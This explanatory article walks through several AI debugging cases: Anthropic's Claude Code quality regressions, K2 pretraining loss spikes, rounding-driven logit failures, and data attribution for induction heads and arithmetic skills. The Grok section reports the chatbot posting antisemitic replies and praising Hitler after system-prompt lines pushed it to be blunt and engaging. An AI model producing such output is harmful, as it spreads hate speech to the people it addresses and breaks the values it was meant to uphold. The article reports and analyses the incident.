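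The second change, on March 26, did contain a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made a particular edit. To save money and time, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made the software clear it again on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

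A developer who opened a new session to test this version would have found nothing wrong. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too soon, because each request with missing reasoning forced the system to process text that it could otherwise have reused. If so, the explanation is more convincing because it accounts for both symptoms.

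The bug was in code that people could read, but several human and automated reviews had missed it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the change and the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

Given these dates, a simple bisection would have found only the first of the three changes. Suppose a developer had one version for each day from March 1 to April 17 and a reliable test of overall quality. The middle version, from late March, would fail because of the effort setting, so the search would continue in the earlier half and end at March 4. Some users doubted that Anthropic had found every problem, and the postmortem's evidence that three changes did harm does not rule out a fourth.

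### Removing instructions one line at a time

The third change was an instruction to write less. Anthropic was preparing to release Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. On April 16, Anthropic told the model to use no more than 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which it runs a command or edits a file) and to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline.

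During the investigation, engineers ran a larger set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. The prompts compared differed only in that line, but Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the result might differ with another prompt.

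The postmortem does not explain why a limit on length made the model worse at programming, though it says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it "smarter on hard problems". Perhaps the model was doing some of its planning in the text between tool calls, and the limit cut that planning short. Anthropic reports no test of this idea and did not need one to repair the product.

### Old instructions in Grok

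Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X when users tag it. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), Grok made some of the Nazi references without prompting. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reports that xAI froze the account that evening, though people could still talk to Grok privately.

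The first explanations involved the model. A statement that evening, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), referred to training and to updating the model. xAI was about to introduce Grok 4, and Cheddar reported that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the company had probably already begun using the new model and would need to retrain it. This was a reasonable guess based on the date alone.

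Later that week, xAI gave a different account. It said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it had updated code that prepared Grok's input on X. The update, which was live for 16 hours, unexpectedly added a set of retired instructions. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model and did not affect its other services using Grok models. If so, those services were a useful comparison, although they differed from the X bot in other ways, such as not having to reply to threads of public posts.

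xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find out which of the added instructions mattered, and it named three instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and told it not to repeat what the post had already said. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. The company deleted the added instructions and restored the account.

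xAI could do all this within days because it was working with a short list of English sentences. Anyone could read them and form a guess, and engineers could test the guess by deleting a sentence and giving the same model the same posts. Anthropic's engineers had the same advantage once they knew which change to examine, whether it was a line of a prompt or a piece of sampling code. None of these tests required anyone to train a model again.

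Outsiders still have to take xAI's result largely on trust. The company's statement gives no figures for how often Grok produced extremist replies with and without each line, so it isn't clear whether all three were necessary or one would have been enough. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line is not among the three that xAI blamed. It was in place before the July 7 update, so it is less likely to explain a sudden change on July 8, but the added lines may have had their effect only in combination with it. xAI could have tested this by removing only the public line, but it did not say in its statement whether it did.

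The ablations also don't explain why the model responded to those sentences by praising Hitler. A person told to be blunt and match the tone of a conversation would not normally do that, and another model might not either. Czopek reports that Grok's training probably played a role along with its instructions. Researchers could check this by giving the same instructions and threads to other models, or to earlier checkpoints of Grok, and comparing the replies. If only some of them produced extremist posts, the difference would have to come from the weights. Deleting the instructions did not change the weights, so a different instruction could bring out the same behavior.

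## A training failure dated to within five steps

Anthropic and xAI could fix the chatbot faults in the last section without changing the weights. Engineers don't have that option when training itself goes wrong. The K2 Team had such a failure while training its 375B model. The team dates the start of the failure to within five steps but gives no cause.

### Loss and loss spikes

In pretraining, the loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. The training loss is the average over a batch. A loss of 0.9 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%. Late in pretraining, the loss falls so slowly that it looks flat, apart from some noise between batches.

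A loss spike is a sudden jump above that level. *K2-V2* (2025), the team's report on its previous model, separates narrow spikes, which pass within a few steps, from wide ones, which last longer. The team rolled training back (loaded an earlier checkpoint and trained again from there) only after wide spikes, because it had seen these hurt the model's later test results.

To count spikes, *K2-Horizon* uses the same score as the earlier report:

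```
z = (current loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × typical deviation)
```

The recent median covers the last 1% of the run's length. The typical deviation is the median distance between the loss and that running median, and multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation. A score above 5 counts as a spike. In one narrow spike, the loss rose for a single step from 0.89 to 1.07, a score of about 15, and training continued unaffected. A wide spike began at step 84,114. The loss reached 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team restarted from step 82,001, and the second attempt went through the same steps normally.

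By this count, the first phase of the 375B's pretraining had 267 spikes, 184 of them on stretches of training that the team later discarded. During the run, a monitor used a simpler rule for when to restart. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and went above 1.2 at least once, the monitor reloaded the last checkpoint from before the loss rose.

### Ten resumes from one checkpoint

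Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The model chooses among 250,624 tokens, so guessing with equal probabilities would give a loss of about 12.4. A loss of 18 is much worse, so the model was giving nearly all of the probability to wrong tokens.

The system resumed training ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538. Five of those had spikes that began between steps 199,538 and 199,542. In the attempt the team shows in detail, the loss passed 9 at step 199,540 and the run stopped three steps later.

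Rolling back further, to step 196,000, ended the pattern. Training repeated the same 3,500 steps and passed step 199,542 without a spike. Four later resumes from step 199,500 also got past it. They presumably loaded the new checkpoint saved at that step during the second pass, though the team does not say so explicitly.

New spikes then appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near 200,520. The system resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, and training got past that stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team deliberately gave the monitor no rule against repeatedly loading the same checkpoint, because repeated failures at one step show an engineer which checkpoint needs attention.

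An earlier K2 model had a similar history on a larger scale. LLM360, the open-model project that includes the K2 models, reports that restarting from checkpoint 160 ended one long spike, but another began at checkpoint 186 of the restarted run. LLM360 published the spiking checkpoints alongside normal ones so other researchers could compare them.

The five steps from 199,538 to 199,542 cover 20,480 passages of text. A person could search that many for oddities, but the search would be useful only if the text were related to the failure.

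### Whether the replays were exact repeats

In describing this episode, the team never states that each attempt received the same batches. It does call the attempts replays, and it could evidently reproduce an order of data, since it says that two pairs of its smaller models received the same batches at every step.

A resumed run does not automatically get identical batches. When training stops, the data loader (the program that reads and prepares the text) may have only partly processed some passages. Unless it has saved its exact position, the resumed run can skip or repeat some text. *Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that avoids this by processing the unfinished text again and dropping whatever the model has already received. This works only because every processing stage gives the same output each time.

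Even with identical batches, the replays were not exact repeats, since only one of the six attempts got through. Rounding is a likely reason, because it can make a sum depend on the order in which numbers are added, and processors working in parallel may add them in a different order on each run. The team ran the model's main calculations in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which neighboring values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. In this format, adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum rounds back down, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. The team summed gradients in a 32-bit format, which makes the effect much smaller but doesn't remove it.

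Such small differences can grow. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), Ant Group's Ling Team reports that minor precision errors added up over long training runs until different hardware gave significantly different results. A replay of 3,500 steps gives rounding differences far more time to build up than a replay of 38. The deeper rollback may only have brought training back to step 199,500 with somewhat different weights and a different optimizer state.

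### What the rollback rules out

The table lists what the team observed and three tests that would have distinguished between the possible causes. "Old" means saved at step 199,500 before the deeper rollback, and "new" means reached after it.

| Weights | Optimizer state | Batches | Spiked at steps 199,538–199,542 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Original | 5 of 6 attempts |
| New | New | Original, probably | 0 of 5 attempts |
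| Old | New | Original | No test reported |
| New | Old | Original | No test reported |
| Old | Old | Replaced | No test reported |

If the first two rows used the same batches, those batches were not enough to cause the spike, because five attempts went through them safely. Something in the old weights or optimizer state must have contributed. If the starting point made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 77 chance of all five spikes falling among the six old attempts. But the five safe attempts probably all descend from a single replay, so the comparison is effectively between one old state and one new one. If the batches differed, we can't conclude that the old state contributed, because the deeper rollback may have avoided some bad text.

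The batches could still have been necessary. Something in the text near step 199,538 may explain why the spikes began so close together. But the five attempts also shared a starting point, and an instability that takes about 40 steps to grow would produce the same timing on any text. Resuming from the old checkpoint with other batches would have distinguished between these explanations.

The deeper rollback also replaced the weights and the optimizer state together, so we can't tell from it which one mattered. An outdated optimizer state alone can cause a spike. *COPUS* (2026) describes spikes that appeared when a training program moved to larger batches and raised the learning rate to match. AdamW's average of squared gradients still reflected the old batches, so for a few steps it made the updates too large. The K2 Team's recipe kept the batch size and learning rate constant through this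 part of the run, so this particular explanation doesn't fit.

The team's settings give a slight reason to suspect the weights more than AdamW's running averages. At each step, AdamW kept 95% of its average of squared gradients and 90% of its average of gradients. By step 199,538, the values saved at step 199,500 made up about 14% of the first average and 2% of the second. But those saved values had influenced every step in between, so this is weak evidence.

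The smaller K2 models, 7B and 32B, were trained on the same batches at every step, yet the 7B had 403 spikes on the path to its final version and the 32B had 100. The text alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model spikes. The two models differ in both size and learning rate, so the comparison doesn't identify the reason for the gap.

### Skipping the batch that set it off

Engineers often respond to a spike by skipping the text that seems to have triggered it. Google's engineers saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. According to *COPUS*, they went back about 100 steps before a spike and skipped the triggering batch. They also replayed the same batches from other checkpoints, and *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) notes that the spikes did not recur. This agrees with the most natural reading of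 the K2 episode, that a batch harmless to one version of a model may destabilize another.

The Ling Team's *Every FLOP Counts* gives a similar explanation, attributing spikes to "specific interactions between the data and optimizer states". When the team's system detects a spike, it skips the update and puts the text back into later batches at random. If the spike continues, it lowers the learning rate. Putting the text back makes sense only if the text is not bad in itself. The report shows that the training loss improved with this method, which is good evidence for the remedy but doesn't test the explanation.

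Chen and colleagues tested whether skipping batches solves the problem or only delays it. They trained a model with 162 million weights at a learning rate high enough to produce spikes. They skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level, and restored the optimizer state from one or two steps earlier. More spikes soon followed. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well.

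The text itself may have little to do with these spikes. In one spike, the worst single prediction came after a passage ending in "Command", where the next token was "ery", completing the word "Commandery". The model strongly predicted "ible", and the loss on "ery" was 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept "ery" as the right answer, the loss fell to 12.7. Changing other words in the passage had similar effects. The researchers found no pattern among the tokens and contexts that caused trouble, so a filter could not have removed them in advance.

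A change to the model's design worked much better. Many models contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model to a standard size. These layers may also have learned multipliers, called gains. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of 162-million-weight models, using the same seed and settings within each pair but including gains in only one of the two models. All five models without gains spiked, and all five with gains trained smoothly. This is close to Mill's Method of Difference, repeated five times, and shows that the missing gains made the difference at these settings, but it doesn't explain how gains prevent spikes.

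### Rounding error in the output layer

Most of the study concerns a slower failure, which the researchers call a time-bomb spike. The loss falls normally for most of the run, then starts to rise and never recovers. The researchers trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens at seven learning rates, and several runs at the higher rates failed this way.

Their explanation starts in the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁ to z_V into probabilities:

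```
pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)]
```

Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by exp(c), so the probabilities stay the same.

Earlier research had found that AdamW tends to push all the logits in one direction together. Suppose there are three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the right answer. The gradient for each logit is its probability, minus 1 for the right answer, which gives −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These add up to zero, so a plain gradient step leaves the average logit where it was. But AdamW divides each gradient by its typical recent size. If the typical sizes are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the three steps become −1, 3 and 2. They no longer cancel, and the average drifts. (AdamW actually applies this to the weights that produce the logits, but the same imbalance arises there.)

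In exact arithmetic, this drift would do no harm. It changes neither the model's predictions nor the gradients that the rest of the model receives, unless training also uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step. The researchers used no weight decay in these runs, so drift can't be the whole explanation.

But computer arithmetic is not exact, and BF16 becomes coarser as numbers get larger. Neighboring values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. If two tokens have logits of 0 and 1, their probabilities are about 27% and 73%. If both logits drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024. BF16 rounds both to −1,024, so each token's probability becomes 50%.

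If this explanation is right, higher precision in the last layer should prevent the failure even while the logits keep growing. Chen and colleagues tested this on models with 28 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens. They changed only the last layer's precision and ran five seeds for each setting. The table shows how many runs failed.

| Last layer | Learning rate 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
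|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations and stored weights | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 16-bit calculations, 32-bit stored weights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 32-bit calculations and stored weights | No result given | No result given | No result given | 0 of 5 |

At the highest learning rate, the models in the first row also failed earlier than those in the second. In these experiments, failure required both growing logits and low-precision (16-bit) arithmetic. The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but those runs stayed stable. When the researchers replaced AdamW in the last layer with SGD with momentum, an older method that does not rescale each gradient separately, the logits hardly grew and the 16-bit runs did not fail.

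Changing the optimizer alters more than the drift, so that test alone would leave some doubt. In a narrower and more convincing test, the researchers subtracted the average from the last layer's weights after each step, which removes only the drift. This correction would not affect training in exact arithmetic, yet it prevented the failure in all five runs, so rounding was probably involved.

The researchers also measured the rounding error directly by recalculating the logits in 32 bits from the same internal values and comparing them with the 16-bit results. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

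Rounding can also distort the gradients computed from the probabilities, and other researchers had published a correction for that. With this correction, none of the five runs with 32-bit stored weights failed within 16 billion tokens, even though the rounding error in their logits kept growing. All five runs with 16-bit stored weights still failed, but later. Large logit errors therefore did not always cause a run to fail within that time, and some of the damage may come through the gradients. Rounding is the cause in either case, but how it leads to failure is less certain than the paper suggests in its main argument.

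### When the trouble began

A search through the checkpoints of a slow failure would date only the symptom, the point where the loss turned upward. By then the logits had been drifting for much of the run and the rounding error was already large, so an engineer who inspected the batches around that date would be looking in the wrong place. Testing each checkpoint for rounding error instead of loss would give an earlier date, but nobody would think to run that test unless they already suspected rounding. A run that ends early can hide the problem completely. When the researchers trained the 28-million-weight model for shorter periods, training finished before the severe symptoms appeared.

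This study does not show what caused the K2-Horizon spikes. The 375B run shared some of the study's conditions, since it combined AdamW with 16-bit calculations and 32-bit stored weights. But its spikes were sudden, and training recovered from them after a rollback. The model is also about 270 times the size of the largest one in the study, and it was trained with weight decay, which tends to delay slow failures. Its learning rate was 0.00014, while the precision tests used rates of up to 0.1. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to spikes that arise naturally in larger models. The K2 Team reports no measurements of logits or rounding error from the steps before 199,538.

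The difference between onset and origin still matters in the K2 case. Training resumed from step 199,500 with a normal loss of about 0.9, but failed five times out of six. If the batches were the same throughout, whatever made the model vulnerable was already there at step 199,500, and the text in the five-step window could at most have triggered the failure.

The team looked for an earlier warning sign in the size of the gradients across all of the 375B's spikes, but found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. That is so close that the rise in gradient size may be part of the spike itself. Problems can also occur without showing up in the loss. During mid-training, the 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next, with no spike in the loss.

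The rollback to step 196,000 got training past the failure, but that doesn't show that the vulnerability arose between steps 196,000 and 199,500. New spikes began within about 400 steps, so the checkpoint at step 196,000 may have had the same weakness, and the replay may have got past the original failure by luck. The team could have tested this by starting several runs from each of the 15 checkpoints in that range, training them on the batches from steps 199,501 to 199,542, and counting the spikes. This would show when the model became vulnerable to those batches, but it may no longer be possible because the team deleted most of its older checkpoints.

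## Skills that appear suddenly in training, and the data behind them

A skill can appear in training as abruptly as the K2 Team's loss spikes did. The best-known example is induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

### When induction heads form

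An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens in a text to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When token A appears again, the head must attend to token B, which followed A the first time, and make the model more likely to predict B next. This usually takes two heads. The first adds information to each token about the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to find the token that followed A and copies it.

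The researchers followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. These models also became much better at using context, an ability called in-context learning. The researchers measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the probability a model gives the right token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

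The two changes might still have had a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine their layers in general, and that induction heads are only one result. They had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so a coincidence in timing would be less surprising there. But no change in the learning rate or weight decay was scheduled in this period, so the timing was easier to interpret than that of the jump between the two phases of K2-Horizon's pretraining.

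Two experiments went beyond timing. The first changed the models' design. For each earlier token, a head computes a list of numbers called a key, and draws most on the tokens whose keys best match the current one. The researchers mixed each key with the one before it:

```
new keyⱼ = a × keyⱼ + (1 − a) × keyⱼ₋₁
```

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. Each key now contains information about the previous token, so a single layer is enough for an induction head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise hardly do, and deeper models developed it earlier. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so the one-layer result counts against the alternative explanation, at least for small models.

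In the second experiment, the researchers disabled individual heads in trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. The researchers did not run this test on their largest models, for which the evidence is mainly correlational.

The result of disabling a head can also depend on the checkpoint. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small model whose induction heads were in its second layer. At the end of training, cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, those first-layer heads had helped reduce the loss directly.

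These experiments show which parts of the model carry the skill, but not which training data led to it. Olsson and colleagues trained some small models on a different dataset and saw the same abrupt change, so the change probably doesn't depend on a particular document.

### Tracing a head to training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the text that helps these heads form. They used the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million weights and a published training recipe. Their method estimates how much a head would improve if one training sample counted slightly more:

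```
influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)
```

The probe f measures how strongly the head promotes the correct next token in repeated random sequences, and ∇f is the direction of change in the head's weights that raises f fastest. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on sample z, and training moves the weights against it. H describes how the loss curves in each direction, so H⁻¹ emphasizes directions in which the loss is flat. A positive score predicts that training more on sample z would strengthen the head. The derivation assumes that the model has reached a minimum of its loss, which isn't true early in training, so the scores need checking.

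For the 14M model, the researchers scored all 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, when its strongest induction head formed, and selected the top 100,000. They then retrained the model, either canceling the gradients of the selected samples and leaving every other sample in its place, or inserting extra copies of the selected samples at step 900. Canceling the gradients delayed or weakened the head, and adding copies made it form sooner. Doing the same to an equal number of random samples had little effect. The other three model sizes gave similar results.

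The highest-scoring samples were very repetitive. They included XML files, LaTeX documents, database entries and strings that repeated the same few letters. Repeated short phrases don't fully explain their effect, because control samples with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences helped less.

Chen, Luo and Pan call the selected samples necessary for the head to develop. That seems too strong, since the models eventually reached similar head scores with or without them. The experiment shows that these samples affected how soon the head formed. Even when the researchers canceled 95% of all samples during the critical period, the head's score rose noticeably.

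The influential samples were also spread evenly over the steps studied. The researchers replaced those in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later steps, and each replacement worked better than random text. An engineer who used bisection to find when the head formed would find much the same text in those batches as in others. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the useful signal builds up steadily and that the head forms once there is enough of it.

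Their last experiment tested whether new text of the same kind would work without the original samples. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, extracted patterns from the 14M model's top samples and wrote programs to generate new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised head scores by 10% to 16% across the four model sizes. For the 160M model, patterns found with the 14M model helped more than patterns found with the 160M model itself.

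In-context learning improved when the researchers changed the training data to strengthen the heads, and got worse when they changed it to weaken them. They present this as causal evidence that the heads produce the ability. But repetitive text might also teach a model other ways to use context, so the changes may not have affected only the heads. The researchers accept that a hidden factor could still be causing both the heads and the ability.

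### Following a loss back through training

The influence formula describes the model near one set of weights and leaves out the path that training took. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) includes that path. It gives every training example a multiplier, which is 1 in the actual run and 0 if the example is removed, and calculates how a tiny change in each multiplier would affect the final loss on a test question.

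Write xₜ for the model's weights and optimizer state together at step t, and T for the last step. The calculation runs backward:

```
D_T = effect of the final state x_T on the test loss
for t = T−1, …, 0:
    scores at step t = (effect of the multipliers on xₜ₊₁) × Dₜ₊₁
    Dₜ               = (effect of xₜ on xₜ₊₁) × Dₜ₊₁
```

D measures how much a small change at a given point in training would affect the final model. An example's total score is the sum of its scores from each step that used it.

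In the one-weight model from the first section, two batches each move the weight halfway to 8, from 0 to 4 and then to 6. The quantity to explain is the final weight. The second batch moved the weight by 2 and nothing came after it, so its score is 2. The first batch moved the weight by 4, but the second batch halves any earlier difference in the weight, so the first batch's score is 4 × ½ = 2. Removing either batch alone would lower the final weight by 2, which matches both scores but not the first batch's logged step of 4.

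The scores also predict that removing both batches would lower the weight by 4, but it would fall by 6. MAGIC calculates the effect of tiny changes exactly, but must extrapolate to predict the effect of removing examples completely. The more data someone removes, the worse the prediction tends to be.

MAGIC fixes the seed and the order of the data, so its scores describe one particular training run. Earlier methods usually estimated what would happen on average if someone trained a new model. MAGIC also needs a separate backward calculation for each test question, and each one takes three to five times as much computation as training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by measuring combinations of questions together and estimating the individual scores from them.

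### Checking the scores by retraining

Researchers test such predictions with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They remove a random subset of the training data, retrain, and record the loss on a test question. After repeating this with many subsets, they compare the order of the predicted losses with the order of the observed ones. Here is an invented example with five subsets:

| Subset removed | Predicted change in loss | Observed change | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
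|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.04 | +0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +0.01 | +0.02 | 3 | 2 |
| C | −0.02 | −0.03 | 5 | 5 |
| D | +0.03 | +0.01 | 2 | 3 |
| E | −0.01 | −0.02 | 4 | 4 |

The ranks differ by one for B and for D, so the squared differences add up to 2. The LDS is Spearman's rank correlation, which for n subsets without ties is

```
1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [n × (n² − 1)] = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9
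```

A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and guessing would give 0 on average. The final score is usually an average or median over several test questions.

Ilyas and Engstrom report that, with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights. The older methods they tried reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. These results don't show whether MAGIC works while a language model is learning a new skill from scratch.

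### Two models that learn arithmetic

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested this on models with 86 million and 152 million weights. Half of the training text came from the web, and half was arithmetic they generated in four forms. The table shows each form for a problem that starts with 5, multiplies by 3 and adds 4.

| Kind of data | Form |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | The problem in a fixed layout with numbered steps, followed by each result (15, then 19) |
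| Primitive facts | Separate operations on unrelated numbers, such as 61 × 3 = 183 and 240 + 4 = 244 |
| Verbal procedures | Sentences that describe each operation and its result |
| Code traces | Lines of code that update a variable, with each new value in a comment |

The four kinds had equal shares of the tokens. Training included several two-step orders, such as multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The test had 200 problems in that missing order, all laid out like the worked examples. To get a problem right, a model had to produce every number correctly.

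Control models trained without arithmetic solved none of the 200 problems. The 86M model solved 189 after a billion tokens. The 152M model solved all 200 within the first billion of its 3 billion training tokens.

The researchers then took four checkpoints of the 152M model, trained each for another 100 steps, and used MAGIC to score every 512-token block of text in those steps. To check the scores, they retrained from each checkpoint 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the blocks each time.

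| Starting step | Problems solved at the start | Loss after the 100 steps | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.342 | 0.991 |
| 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.101 | 0.863 |
| 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.0067 | 0.992 |
| 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.00055 | 0.991 |

MAGIC therefore predicted very well how removing data would affect the model before, during and after it learned the skill. But the 100 steps were not part of the original run, and they used text the model had not yet seen and batches eight times as large. The scores show which text would affect the model at each checkpoint, but they don't identify the batches from which it originally learned the skill.

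Lee and colleagues also tried a method that takes much less compute, comparing each block's gradient with the gradient of the test loss at the starting checkpoint. It could not predict what retraining would do (its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21), even though it plausibly ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful. Ciaperoni and colleagues ranked their medical training examples with a similar comparison, so the same doubt applies to their ranking, although the settings differ.

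### Why the whole run was too long

MAGIC failed when applied to all 30,518 steps of the 86M model's training. The backward quantity D grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, it grows by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, which is more than a 32-bit number can hold. Almost 45% of the blocks had no usable score.

Limiting the size of D gave every block a score, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure came from just 12 retrainings, so neither differs clearly from zero. Limiting D also makes the calculation inexact.

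Shorter tests suggest that length was a problem even without the limit. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS for the 86M model was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in related methods, which treat each training step as a straight line near the actual path. The small errors add up over the remaining steps, and a higher learning rate makes each one larger. For one small network, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 raised the correlation with retraining from about 0.21 to 0.79.

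### Which results carry over to another run

Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in several 86M runs that differed in batch size, optimizer or a small constant in the optimizer's formula. The rankings from different runs were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09), as were the rankings from different seeds (0.00 to 0.08). The top 5% of blocks in one run overlapped with the top 5% in another about as much as two random selections would.

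The correlation between the rankings from the larger-batch run and the other-optimizer run was 0.01. Poor measurement probably doesn't explain this, because each set of scores predicted its own run well, with an LDS of at least 0.97 for the larger batch and 0.84 for the other optimizer. A block's effect depends on the weights it acts on and on the training steps that follow, and both differ from run to run.

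Chen, Luo and Pan, by contrast, report that their top samples changed little with different seeds. They describe this test as a check on incidental randomness in their pipeline, so it may not have involved separately trained models. They also measured something much narrower, the copying done by a single head.

In the arithmetic study, results were much more stable for kinds of data. Lee and colleagues took the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks and compared each kind's share of each group with its share of all the text. At step 2,114 of the 152M run, worked examples appeared about 2.6 times as often as expected among the most helpful blocks and 2.4 times as often among the most harmful. Primitive facts appeared about 2.1 or 2.2 times as often as expected in both groups, and web text had less than a fifth of its expected share in either. The broad pattern held across seeds,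 batch sizes and optimizers, though it weakened once the models had mastered the skill.

Individual blocks of worked examples could raise or lower the test loss substantially, but their average effect was close to zero.

Suppose bisection had placed an improvement in the 152M model between steps 2,114 and 2,718. That interval contains 604 batches of 64 blocks, or about 39,000 blocks. A reliable ranking of those blocks would help explain why this particular model improved when it did. It would barely help a team starting another run with a new seed, because the same blocks would rank in a nearly unrelated order. That team could still use the finding that worked examples and primitive facts affect the loss far more than web text does.

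MAGIC might not be able to produce even the ranking for this one run. The interval is six times as long as the windows in which MAGIC worked for this model, and its batches are much smaller. The one 86M test with 64 blocks per step had an LDS of 0.08, but it also covered more steps, so it isn't clear how much the batch size mattered.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction to argue that developers should look for properties of useful data. Developers can test these properties on new text and other checkpoints. Some of these researchers also worked on the arithmetic study.

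### Removing one kind of data

To measure how much the skill depended on each kind of data, Lee and colleagues went back to step 2,114, where the 152M model solved 17 problems. They prepared 25,600 blocks, removed 3,200 that were either of one kind or randomly selected, and trained on the rest for eight passes. They ran each version with three seeds.

| Blocks removed | Average problems solved, of 200 |
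|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Web text | 163 |

Without worked examples, the model failed even the 17 problems it could already solve. Removing the verbal procedures reduced the share of arithmetic by the same amount but had little effect, so a general shortage of arithmetic can't explain the failures. The effects of removing code traces and verbal procedures did not differ significantly from the effect of removing data at random. The gain from removing web text is hard to interpret, because removing it also raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57%.

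The worked examples were the only data in the same layout as the test. Models trained without them may have lost the ability to answer in that layout while still being able to do the arithmetic. Testing those models in the verbal or code format would help show whether they had lost the arithmetic or only the layout, but the paper gives their results only for the original layout. Primitive facts had a different layout and never chained two operations, so the smaller loss from removing them is better evidence about arithmetic itself.

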